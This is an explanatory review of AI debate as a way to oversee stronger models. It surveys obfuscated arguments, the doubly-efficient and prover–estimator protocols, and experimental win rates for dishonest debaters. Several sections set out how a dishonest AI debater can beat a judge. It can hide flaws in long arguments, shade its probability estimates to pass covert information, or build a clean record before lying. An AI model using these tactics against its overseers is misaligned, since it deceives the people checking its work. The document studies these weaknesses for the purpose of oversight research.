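Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether any string of 40 zeros and ones passes a certain test. Alice has a sound proof that such a string exists, but the proof doesn't reveal which one it is. Bob says there is none, and splits his claim in two: no string starting with 0 passes, and no string starting with 1 passes. Alice knows at least one of these is false but not which, so she challenges one at random. Bob then splits the challenged claim by the second digit, and so on. After 40 rounds the judge checks a single string. If only one string passes the test, Alice has about a one in a trillion chance of reaching it.

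Having more errors to find helps less than one might expect. If k errors lie scattered through Bob's argument, each random choice between halves leaves half of them behind on average, so after r rounds the expected number still in play is

k / 2ʳ.

After log₂(k) rounds about one is left, and a few rounds later there is probably none. Here is an argument of about a million steps, 1,000 of them wrong:

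| Rounds | Steps still in play | Errors still in play, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 15 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.001 |

After twenty rounds of debate, the last step has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the same as a step picked at random at the start, so the debate has not helped Alice.

Bob can also spread an error out on purpose. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, both debaters know how many numbers in a large range have some property. They can also count small ranges exactly, but they can only estimate medium-sized ones. Bob overstates the total by 64 and splits the excess evenly between the two halves of the range, so each half's count is about 32 too high. Alice can't tell which half to challenge because her estimates are too rough. After six rounds of halving, the excess is about one. If the range is still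 too large to count, a few more rounds will probably leave Bob defending a correct number.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on further debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could do the same in ordinary language. They call an argument obfuscated if both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, a few false steps are enough to make it fail, neither debater knows where those steps are, and the argument is too long to search at random. As far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they were studying.

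Bob can use formal logic to defend a false claim F without knowing where his argument fails. He picks a statement P that he thinks is as likely to be true as false, then argues that P is true and that P implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If P is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If P is false, the first is false and the second is true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. Bob can split each claim again. To support P, he picks another statement Q with even odds and argues that Q implies P, and that if Q implies P, then P is true. Splitting both claims this way gives him four, of which one is false, and each has a 25 percent chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, he has 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

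In a physics debate, Bob does this less formally. He looks for subclaims that an honest debater might plausibly make, and that would probably be true if his answer were right but have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the judge's difficulty with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but there is no known fast way to find them. Bob says it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. Alice can prove that the test is reliable, so she knows one of his claims is false, but if she could say which one at every split, she could factor the number. Bob can likewise say that her proof must contain a mistake somewhere but that he can't tell where. A judge who checks a random step will always find it correct in Alice's proof and almost always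 find it correct in Bob's argument.

They don't think this particular example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that look like a search for factors. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to recognize. They were long and a single error could invalidate them, but the same was true of the honest ones. Two honest arguments already had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. The debaters' remaining disagreements were so small that the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater.

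A commenter suggested that Alice start a debate about whether Bob's argument is obfuscated. But she may find it hard to defend her claim that it is. After working through hundreds of physics problems, she may feel that Bob's approach is messier than necessary, but be unable to break that feeling down into steps a layperson could follow.

The team had hoped that debate could verify any answer supported by an argument people can follow step by step, whatever its length. For debate with cross-examination, this meant problems in NEXP. With debaters of limited power, Barnes and Christiano now expect debate to reach only MA, the class of problems whose solutions have a short proof that a judge can check quickly using random choices. Debate could still handle longer arguments if they are robust, meaning they fail only if they contain many errors.

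### Accept, draw or reject

The rules of a debate must cover what happens when nobody finds a flaw in an argument. Under the 2019 rules, an unrefuted argument counted as correct. Suppose instead that the designers can choose how to treat it, and that a debater offers an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. The opponent picks one step at random and the judge checks it. The table gives the average payoff to the debater who made the argument, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

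| If the checked step is correct | The claim is false and one step is wrong | The claim is true and every step is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the argument | +0.998 | +1 |
| Declare a draw | −0.001 | 0 |
| Reject the argument | −1 | −1 |

Computer scientists want a proof system to be *sound* and *complete*. It is sound if wrong answers fail against an honest opponent, whatever the dishonest side does. It is complete if a debater with the right answer can get it accepted, whatever the opponent does. Accepting unrefuted arguments is complete but not sound, because Bob's lie wins 99.9 percent of the time. Rejecting them is sound, but then no long honest argument can win, so the system is not complete.

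A draw is worth half a win, which is what honest debaters average against each other, so Bob gives up almost nothing by lying on any question for which he can build a long enough argument.

Under each rule, the true claim and the false one earn amounts that differ by at most 0.002. Changing the rule raises or lowers both together. The judge would have to check 950 of the 1,000 steps to tell them apart with 95 percent reliability.

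Win rates can also reward overconfidence when debaters give probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and Alice says 98 percent while Bob says 99.99 percent. A judge who rewards the better forecast will prefer Bob whenever the claim is true, which is 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore trained for the highest expected score instead of the most wins, using a rule that rewards accurate probabilities. Under the logarithmic score described earlier, Alice averages −0.14 and Bob averages −0.27, because his score is much lower than hers in the 2 percent of cases where the claim is false.

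### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoid the search. From here on, Alice makes the argument, honestly or not, and Bob tries to refute it. Alice has to write out every step in a form that a person could judge. Bob can read all of it, so he only has to point to a bad step, and the judge checks that one.

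The name refers to two kinds of efficiency. An honest Alice does little more work than she would need to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the work is. For example, if an AI drafted a contract, human raters would read a small, fixed number of its sentences.

People don't always agree about a sentence, so one version of the protocol deals in probabilities. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set it out roughly as follows:

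1. Alice estimates the chance that the next step comes out as yes. She might say that 70 percent of people would call a clause fair.
2. Random numbers from both debaters settle the step as yes or no with that probability, so neither can steer the result.
3. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it by saying that her estimate is wrong.
4. If he stops it, the judge collects human judgements on that step. Bob wins if Alice's estimate was off by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise she wins.
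5. If he never objects, the last step gives the verdict.

If Alice's claim is correct, she has a strategy that wins at least two-thirds of the time, whatever Bob does. The number of judgements doesn't depend directly on the number of steps, but it can still be large. It depends on how far errors in single judgements can shift the final result, and even when they can shift it by no more than their own size, the formula requires more than ten million samples of the disputed step. That number is a safety margin for the proof, and nobody would run a debate that way.

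Holland and colleagues show that the tolerance also lets Alice convey information about an unrelated matter by shading her estimates slightly in every round, without hurting her chance of winning. The total information she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

If Alice had to write out her whole argument, she couldn't hide a flaw in an unstated step. A dishonest Alice would need about a trillion lines to argue that no 40-digit string passes the test. But an honest Alice with a very long argument couldn't write hers out either. For a piece of software, she would have to supply documentation that already answered every plausible criticism. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that keep the double economy but have a single AI convince the judge, without an opponent.

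### Prover–estimator debate

The same three researchers returned to short debates in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true and no longer has to find the bad step. Alice, the prover, has to show that one of his estimates is wrong, which she can't do if neither of them can locate the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability for yes.
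2. A random draw with Bob's probability produces a yes or a no. Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. A random draw from these probabilities shows what they imply for the main claim. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
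5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 3 to 5 with it.
6. At the bottom, the judge answers the last small question, and Alice gains or loses by comparison with Bob's probability for it.

The scoring is zero-sum, and the stakes rise in every round so that a late reward can outweigh everything before it.

Suppose the question is whether most of nine studies support a drug, and six of them do. The debate has one round of subclaims, one for each study. The stakes are 1/9 for the first answer, 1/3 for the consistency check in step 4, and 1 for the judge's check. Alice truthfully answers yes. Bob can be honest, or he can start by saying that yes has only a 10 percent chance of being right.

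| Alice's average reward from | Bob is honest | Bob says 10%, then is honest about the studies | Bob says 10% and stays consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first answer | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| the consistency check | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| the judge's check | 0 | 0 | at least 0.30 |
| Total | 0.11 | 0.31 | at least 0.31 |

In the last column, Bob has to make it look 90 percent likely that there is no majority. For there to be no majority, at least two of the six supporting studies must fail, so he has to give each of them, on average, a 30 percent chance of failing. Alice picks the study whose chance of failing he has overstated most, and the judge confirms it. Either way, Bob loses more by lying than he gains.

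Suppose Alice lies with an obfuscated argument. She answers yes to a question whose answer is no, and offers 100 subclaims that must all hold. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives yes a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 99 percent chance of being true. His numbers are consistent, and Alice earns nothing from the first two sources. If she picks a subclaim and says that Bob's probability is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages zero. She would have earned 0.11 by truthfully answering no, so lying leaves her worse off even though nobody has found the false subclaim.

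The general result has two parts. Let d be the number of levels of subclaims, and let ρ measure how delicate the argument is.

- If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can average at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob. This is completeness.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average to at most a/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where a is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is an error that shrinks as Bob does more work. This is soundness, averaged over questions.

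If Alice is right on 80 percent of questions, she can therefore earn at most about 80 percent of the honest reward. Researchers could use her average reward to see whether training had worked, which the win rate in ordinary self-play can't show. But they would need a well-trained Bob, because a weak Bob would let a dishonest Alice score highly.

### The arguments that stability leaves out

An argument is ρ-stable if shifting the probability of every subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. With six supporting studies out of nine, ρ is 3. With five out of nine, ρ is 5, because losing any one of the five would overturn the majority. If 100 subclaims must all hold, ρ is 100.

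Completeness requires stability, although soundness doesn't. Suppose that all 100 subclaims are true this time. Bob lies in the same words as before, giving yes a probability of zero and saying that one unknown subclaim is false. Alice can earn only 0.01, by picking any subclaim and having the judge confirm it. She would have earned 0.11 by wrongly agreeing with Bob that the answer is no.

The protocol therefore rejects long, delicate arguments. The problem Barnes and Christiano posed, telling the honest ones from the obfuscated ones, remains. Bob behaves the same way whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, and Alice's reward differs by 0.01. She may be able to see immediately whether any given subclaim is sound, as a mathematician can with a lemma, but she can't use that to win. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that the protocol can fail on questions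 to which both debaters know the answer.

Better rules may not help much. Li and colleagues let Bob win outright by showing that Alice's argument is too delicate, and they prove that their protocol is close to the best possible if the only way to learn about human judgements is to ask for them. For an argument with d levels, their protocol takes on the order of ρᵈ questions to find a flaw. If each claim splits into nine subclaims over five levels and ρ is 3, that is 243 questions, compared with 59,049 to check everything. But if all nine subclaims must hold each time, ρ is 9 and the protocol takes as many questions as checking everything.

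Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras suggest using computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would cover some of the worst cases, but it wouldn't help with a long chain of informal reasoning, such as the physics arguments, unless the honest debater could find several independent lines of support.

### Evidence that shares a mistake

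An honest debater can make a delicate argument more stable by backing each subclaim with several pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. This works if the pieces fail independently, but the protocol can't check that they do. If they don't, it may accept a false claim.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post whose author says that no specialist has checked it, calculates how much correlated errors can matter. Suppose each of 11 sources is wrong 10 percent of the time. If they err independently, the majority is wrong in about 0.03 percent of cases. If they all rely on the same flawed dataset and fail together, the majority is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and adding more sources of the same kind doesn't help. In both cases, a judge who tests any one source will find a 10 percent error rate.

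The arithmetic is correct, and partial overlap between the sources' errors can be even worse than complete overlap. If errors always occur in exactly six of the 11 sources at once, the majority is wrong in about 18 percent of cases, although each source is wrong only 10 percent of the time. Even if the correlation between errors is only 0.01, an unlimited number of sources is worth no more than 100 independent ones.

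The post challenges a theorem about voting in the 2025 version of the paper. The current version omits the theorem but still recommends voting. As a partial defence, the post proposes estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same prover, but notes that a patient liar could build up a clean record first.

### Can models learn to play it?

The soundness proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not how to train him. It constructs his strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. The bound on his size also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is about 134 million for nine subclaims and a billion billion for 20. Real models may not need to be nearly as large as the bound, but stability requires many pieces of evidence, and the bound grows quickly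 with each one.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both roles. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages, and both debaters started from the same small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. In place of a human judge, larger models (gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) checked the final subclaims several times and took a majority vote. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. Bob learned in every iteration from how far his probabilities were from the judge's answers. Alice learned from her rewards only in every fifth iteration, so that Bob could keep up.

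Neither Alice nor Bob improved much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of her distance from the original model stayed almost flat, so training had barely changed her. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and Alice's reward stayed near zero. The largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave each of them a probability near 50 percent even though he had the passage. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, and they say it doesn't refute the protocol. They also call the failure structural and not a matter of scale, but that is hard to establish with models that couldn't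 yet break a claim into sensible parts. In their abstract, they describe agents that exploit Bob's weaknesses, but Alice hardly changed during training, so she can't have learned to exploit much.

The result is still discouraging because Bob's probabilities remained poor even though he learned from the judge's answers on his subclaims, which is more help than he would get on questions that people can't check. The experiment didn't test obfuscation itself, since the debates were shallow and nobody planted hidden flaws or measured whether Alice used them. Guan and Hou recommend training Bob by himself until his probabilities are reliable, and only then testing Alice and Bob together on deep arguments with hidden errors.

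## How often have dishonest debaters won in experiments?

In experiments with assigned positions and no debate training, dishonest debaters have won about 2 to 30 percent of debates, depending on who was lying and what the judge could check.

### Physics puzzles at OpenAI, 2019

The experiments from 2019 to 2024 are dated because they used human debaters or models that newer ones have far surpassed. The debates between people at OpenAI are the oldest. Barnes and colleagues used short, tricky problems, such as one about a melting iceberg from the book *Thinking Physics*. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted questions that smart judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what happened but nobody on the team could explain it.

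At first, the debaters took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters. The team planned to have many online workers judge the transcripts, but such workers tend to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, which is partly why the team set its target of over 90 percent accuracy.

The honest debater often couldn't keep the debate on the flawed step. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly and varied in density. The dishonest side pretended not to understand and replied with another question. Dishonest debaters also did well when they chose how to break the problem down. They could then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer, while the honest debater spent the debate attacking their approach instead of building a case.

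Free-form debate had no formal way to concede. The team responded to these failures with later rules that let debaters concede single objections. It kept changing the rules as problems turned up and reported no overall win rate.

### Stories the judge has not read

The next experiments used questions about stories, where a quotation can settle a dispute. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, argued about science fiction stories of around 28,000 characters. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. The debaters could not concede.

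Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates, so the dishonest debater won 16 percent. If the judges had guessed, the dishonest debater would have won about 50 percent. In consultancy, where a single human adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges were right 74 percent of the time.

Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem here, perhaps because it is easier to refute a false claim about a story by quoting the text than to refute a false step in a long physics argument. Two experiments in 2022 had found no significant benefit from debate on questions from the same collection. Those debates lasted only one or two turns, and the judges could skim the story for 90 seconds and so needed the debaters less.

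Many of the dishonest side's wins came from mistakes by the honest side. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 33 percent, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or right after changing their mind, before anyone could respond to their reasoning.

When GPT-4 played both debaters, the dishonest one won 22 percent of 87 debates, compared with 16 percent when people debated. The difference is within sampling error. As a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, GPT-4 fooled the judge 13 percent of the time, while people did so 40 percent of the time. But it also defended the truth badly, and a dishonest win rate depends as much on the honest debater's skill as on the dishonest debater's. In debates, GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35 percent of what it quoted was repetition.

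Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question with better AI debaters. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for assigned answers over three rounds, and for each argument another model chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time and a GPT-4 Turbo judge 76 percent. Without a debate, people were right 60 percent of the time and the model judge 48 percent. The dishonest debater therefore won 12 percent of the time with human judges and 24 percent with the model judge. The human baseline came from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain in human accuracy is approximate.

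Verified quotations kept the dishonest debater's win rate down. The model judge did worse when debaters could only write arguments, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. The judge did better when debaters could only quote than when they could both quote and argue. The honest side again failed to use its full advantage, and poor choice of quotations contributed to 67 percent of the wrong verdicts human judges gave in debates.

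The rules had no option to concede, but models told to defend a wrong answer often conceded anyway. Khan and colleagues treated this as a bias and reduced it by giving the dishonest debater the most tempting wrong answer and rewriting the prompts. Such concessions can make the dishonest win rate misleadingly low. If dishonest debaters conceded a third of debates and won 18 percent of the rest, their overall win rate would be 12 percent.

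Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, repeated the experiment for about $60, with 40 questions and no selection of persuasive drafts. The GPT-4 Turbo judge was right 33 times, so the dishonest debater won 17.5 percent of the debates. The judge got only 16 questions right with no help and 13 with a dishonest consultant. (Fleming gives consultancy an average accuracy of 57.5 percent, but the counts for honest and dishonest consultants work out to 65 percent.)

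Judges in these experiments had no stake in the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged claims about COVID-19 on which many already had views. They were right 70.1 percent of the time after a debate, so the side defending the wrong verdict won about 30 percent of the time. Model judges playing particular kinds of people were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters knew who they were addressing and 77.3 percent when they didn't, so knowing the audience gave the dishonest side no clear advantage.

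### Debaters who choose their side

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy when the experimenters assigned the answers. But according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, it produced no positive results on closed-book tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. In these tests, the debaters had no hidden text to quote from and knew more than the judge only because they were stronger models.

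Kenton and colleagues also doubted that consultancy was a hard baseline for debate to beat, because an assigned consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likewise says that debate's advantage depends on this condition, and notes that a user usually has just one model's answer to accept or reject.

They therefore compared open debate with open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. The opponent in open debate could not concede, because it had to disagree even when the protagonist was right. The judge followed the protagonist less often than it followed the open consultant. This made the judge slightly less accurate when the protagonist was right, but also less likely to endorse a wrong answer.

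Whether that trade improves accuracy depends on how often the protagonist is right. On the questions without a hidden text, it chose the correct answer 84 percent of the time. If an opponent makes the judge reject an extra 5 percent of the correct answers, the judge gets 4.2 more verdicts wrong in every 100. Only 16 answers in 100 are wrong, so the opponent has to expose more than a quarter of them, beyond those the judge would have caught anyway, to make up for this. The trade could still be worthwhile in training, where rewarding a wrong answer may matter more than rejecting a correct one.

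### How able the judge has to be

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled how oversight weakens as the stronger side's advantage grows. They gave AI models separate Elo ratings for general ability and for each of four oversight games. They treated each game rating as rising linearly with general ability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a model is bad at the game, and on the upper one, more general ability no longer helps.

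At a gap of 400 points in general Elo, the calculated success rate for debate was 51.7 percent. On the usual Elo scale, a player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. The rates for the other games were much lower, at 13.5 percent for Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0 percent for finding backdoors in code, and 9.4 percent for a war game. All four rates fell further when the system under oversight was stronger.

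These figures come from fitted curves for a chain of oversight, in which each trusted model checks a stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. So 51.7 percent does not mean a liar won 48.3 percent of actual debates. Debate's lead over the other games may also be partly due to its 50 percent guessing baseline.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the level of ability below which a judge stops benefiting from debate. They extended their tests of a proposer and a critic to mathematics and used eight combinations of models and tasks. After a commenter questioned their use of macro-F1, they also reported balanced accuracy. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy from consultancy to debate. A number followed by B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

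| Judge | Debaters | Task | Change, in percentage points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | logic | +14.0 | +6.3 to +22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | logic | +13.1 | +4.8 to +21.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | code | +14.3 | +10.8 to +17.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | math | +6.3 | +3.2 to +9.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B | math | +5.8 | +2.6 to +9.2 |
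| gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B | code | +1.1 | −1.1 to +3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | math | +2.3 | −0.8 to +5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | −0.7 | −3.9 to +2.4 |

The smallest judge gained nothing measurable on either task. Elasky and colleagues found that judges that failed to benefit summarised the critic's argument instead of checking it, and made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did check. How capable a judge must be to benefit depends on the subject, since gpt-oss-20B gained on math but not on code.

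Even on math, debate did better than consultancy only because the consultant's explanations made the judge worse. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, had a macro-F1 of 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution, 0.746 after a full debate, and 0.682 after full consultancy.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of a weak judge from the effect of a wide size gap between judge and debaters. Qwen3-4B is the smallest judge, but its debaters are also almost nine times its size, while Qwen3.5-122B is only three and a half times the size of its judge. Testing Qwen3-4B with debaters only slightly larger than itself would show which of the two matters.

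Judges that benefited still relied heavily on the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's conclusions without scrutiny.

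A critic in this experiment chooses whether to agree, so it can in effect concede at the start. Nobody has to lie, so the experiment yields no dishonest win rate. One commenter, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, said it sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. A mistaken critic has no reason to steer the judge away from the mistake, as a liar would.

### Why a few fact checks can hurt

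A small test in 2026 found that letting the judge do a little fact-checking made lying easier.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote descriptions, each about a page long, of three fictional continents. It also helped supply 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for assigned answers over three rounds, with no option to concede. Each question was debated three times, for 318 debates in all. The judge was either another copy of the 70B model or the smaller Llama 3 8B, and neither saw the description. After reading the debate, the judge could ask a fact checker whether the description supported particular claims. The fact checker was a further copy of the 70B model that had the description.

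| Fact checks allowed | Dishonest win rate, 70B judge | Dishonest win rate, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (39 debates) | not tested |

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without fact checks but incorrectly with them. In about 60 percent of these cases with the 70B judge, the fact checker had contradicted a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text stated that the government had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The checker should have answered that the text didn't address this, but it answered no, and the honest side lost credibility.

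About 80 percent of the 8B judge's cases had a different cause. The judge picked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, the checker confirmed it, and the judge then trusted the rest of the argument. One question asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country compared with its rival. The correct answer was that it had strengthened the country, which learned to smelt iron while the rival lost 60 percent of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater stressed that the rival still controlled the mountain passes. Confirming that claim would give the judge almost no evidence about which answer was right, because both debaters could accept it. A confirmed claim supports an answer only if the claim is more likely to be true when that answer is right than when it is wrong.

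The 70B judge also had little to gain from checking. Without checks, it was right in 312 debates and wrong in six, so checks could correct at most six verdicts and had to be very reliable to avoid spoiling more than they corrected. With two checks, the judge was wrong in 30 debates, which means the checks spoiled at least 24 correct verdicts.

A single misleading answer can decide the debate when there are only one or two checks, but it has less influence when there are 20. That would explain why the dishonest win rate fell again at five checks and at 20, although the test didn't establish that this was the cause.

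The checks also came after the debaters had finished, so they couldn't discourage lying. A debater who expected them might avoid false claims, or learn to fill its argument with true but irrelevant ones. The test shows only how a judge uses facts about a fixed transcript.

### How much of this could be chance

The zero at 20 checks looks like perfect oversight, but it rests on only 39 debates. If a dishonest debater wins each debate with probability d, and the debates are independent, the chance of no wins is

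(1 − d)³⁹.

If the dishonest side's true win rate were about 7.4 percent, it would have a 5 percent chance of winning none of 39 debates, so a true rate of about 7 percent is compatible with the result. If 20 checks made no difference compared with none, and the true rate was 1.9 percent, the dishonest side would win none of 39 debates almost half the time. The data therefore don't show that 20 checks are better than no checks.

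Each question was used in three debates, which makes the evidence weaker than if all the debates were independent. If the honest case on a question is hard to make, the dishonest debater may win all three debates on it. In the extreme case, 318 debates give no more information than 106. With the 70B judge, the rise from 1.9 to 9.4 percent is about 4.2 standard errors if all debates are independent and 2.4 if only the questions are, so it is probably real. With the 8B judge, the rise from 18.6 to 26.1 percent is 2.3 standard errors under the first assumption but only 1.3 under the second, which could easily be chance. Both judges saw the same transcripts with and without checks, so comparing each judge's two verdicts on each transcript would measure the effect more precisely.

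The same problem affects the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where human judges gave roughly 480 verdicts on debates about 47 questions. If every verdict is independent, the 95 percent range around the 12 percent dishonest win rate is about 9 to 15 percent. If each question counts once, it is about 3 to 21 percent. The human debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reused questions less, about 1.5 times each on average, and a range of 10 to 22 percent is reasonable for them. With Fleming's 40 questions, the range is 7 to 33 percent, which is too wide to tell whether not selecting persuasive drafts made any difference.

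The table compares dishonest win rates from experiments in which the debaters had assigned positions and the judge had no fact checker.

| Debaters and task | Judge | Could a debater concede? | Accuracy without a debate | Dishonest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, stories (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*) | people | no | about 50% | 16% |
| GPT-4, stories (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*) | people | no, the prompt forbade it | about 50% | 22% |
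| GPT-4 Turbo, stories (Khan and colleagues) | people | no, but some did in their arguments | 60% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, stories (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | no, but some did in their arguments | 48% | 24% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, stories (Fleming) | GPT-4 Turbo | no | 40% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fictional worlds | Llama 3.3 70B | no | none reported | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fictional worlds | Llama 3 8B | no | none reported | 18.6% |

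The dishonest debater's win rate was lowest without checks. The 70B judge knew nothing about the fictional world except what the debaters told it, yet it was right 98 percent of the time. The missing baseline matters here because some of that accuracy could come from the wording of the answers, which a judge who saw no debate could also have used.

### What a low rate shows when the liar had no choice

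All of these rates are below 50 percent, but honesty is the better strategy only if the best available lies also win less than half the time, and these experiments probably didn't include those lies. Apart from sampling error, a better liar could win at least as often as the measured rate against the same honest debater.

As a consultant, GPT-4 fooled judges about a third as often as people did, which shows that a model prompted to lie can win far less often than the best possible liar would. In the debate about the blockade, the dishonest Llama model admitted that iron output had risen and that the rival had lost toll revenue, and argued only about how much this mattered. A model with a stronger incentive to win might well have denied both facts, and a judge who could not check them would not have been able to catch the lie.

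Dishonest human debaters may not have tried everything they could to win. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* warns that they may "give up too easily", and their incentive to keep trying was a place on a leaderboard. Reading the transcripts doesn't settle whether a better lie would have won, because the reader would have to think of that lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

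Khan and colleagues chose the best of 16 drafts, which selects somewhat for stronger arguments. But if a model writes a particularly deceptive argument once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 16 drafts will include one only 1.6 percent of the time. Training could lead the model to make such arguments routinely after a few successes.

The ban on conceding can lower the win rate by keeping hopeless debates in the count. Suppose dishonest debaters win 16 of 100 debates and see early on that 50 of the others are hopeless. Their win rate would be 16 percent if they had to argue every debate to the end, but 32 percent if they could concede those 50 and the experimenters counted only contested debates, even though their skill at lying would be the same.

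Better debaters might still lower the dishonest win rate, because the honest side made so many avoidable mistakes. Khan and colleagues found that when they selected for more persuasive arguments, debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones, and judge accuracy rose. With consultants, the same selection helped the wrong answers more, and judge accuracy fell. These results favour debate over consultancy, at least where the honest side can quote from a text and each argument is picked from at most a few dozen drafts.

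## What happens when debaters are trained to win?

Few teams have trained debaters to win, although only training can show whether honesty wins against debaters that have practised lying. Guan and Hou tried training models with prover–estimator debate, but it barely changed them.

### Debaters with assigned answers

Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt to train debaters to win in a 2023 update from Anthropic. Versions of Claude 2 argued for both answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and its reward was based on how strongly the judge preferred its answer. Over 50 training steps, the debaters became more convincing, and judge accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent.

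But the judge was learning too, from the true answers. For any one version of the judge, stronger debaters had no strong effect on accuracy, so most of the improvement probably came from the judge's training. A second judge that trained on the same questions without reading any arguments stayed at about 67 percent, so the first judge hadn't just learned to guess from the questions alone.

Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed while training the debaters. Their debater, a version of Llama 3 8B, wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training favored whichever speech left the judge more confident in that side. Its chance of beating an average debater rose from 31 to 67 percent, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training also made consultants more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate when evaluating them.

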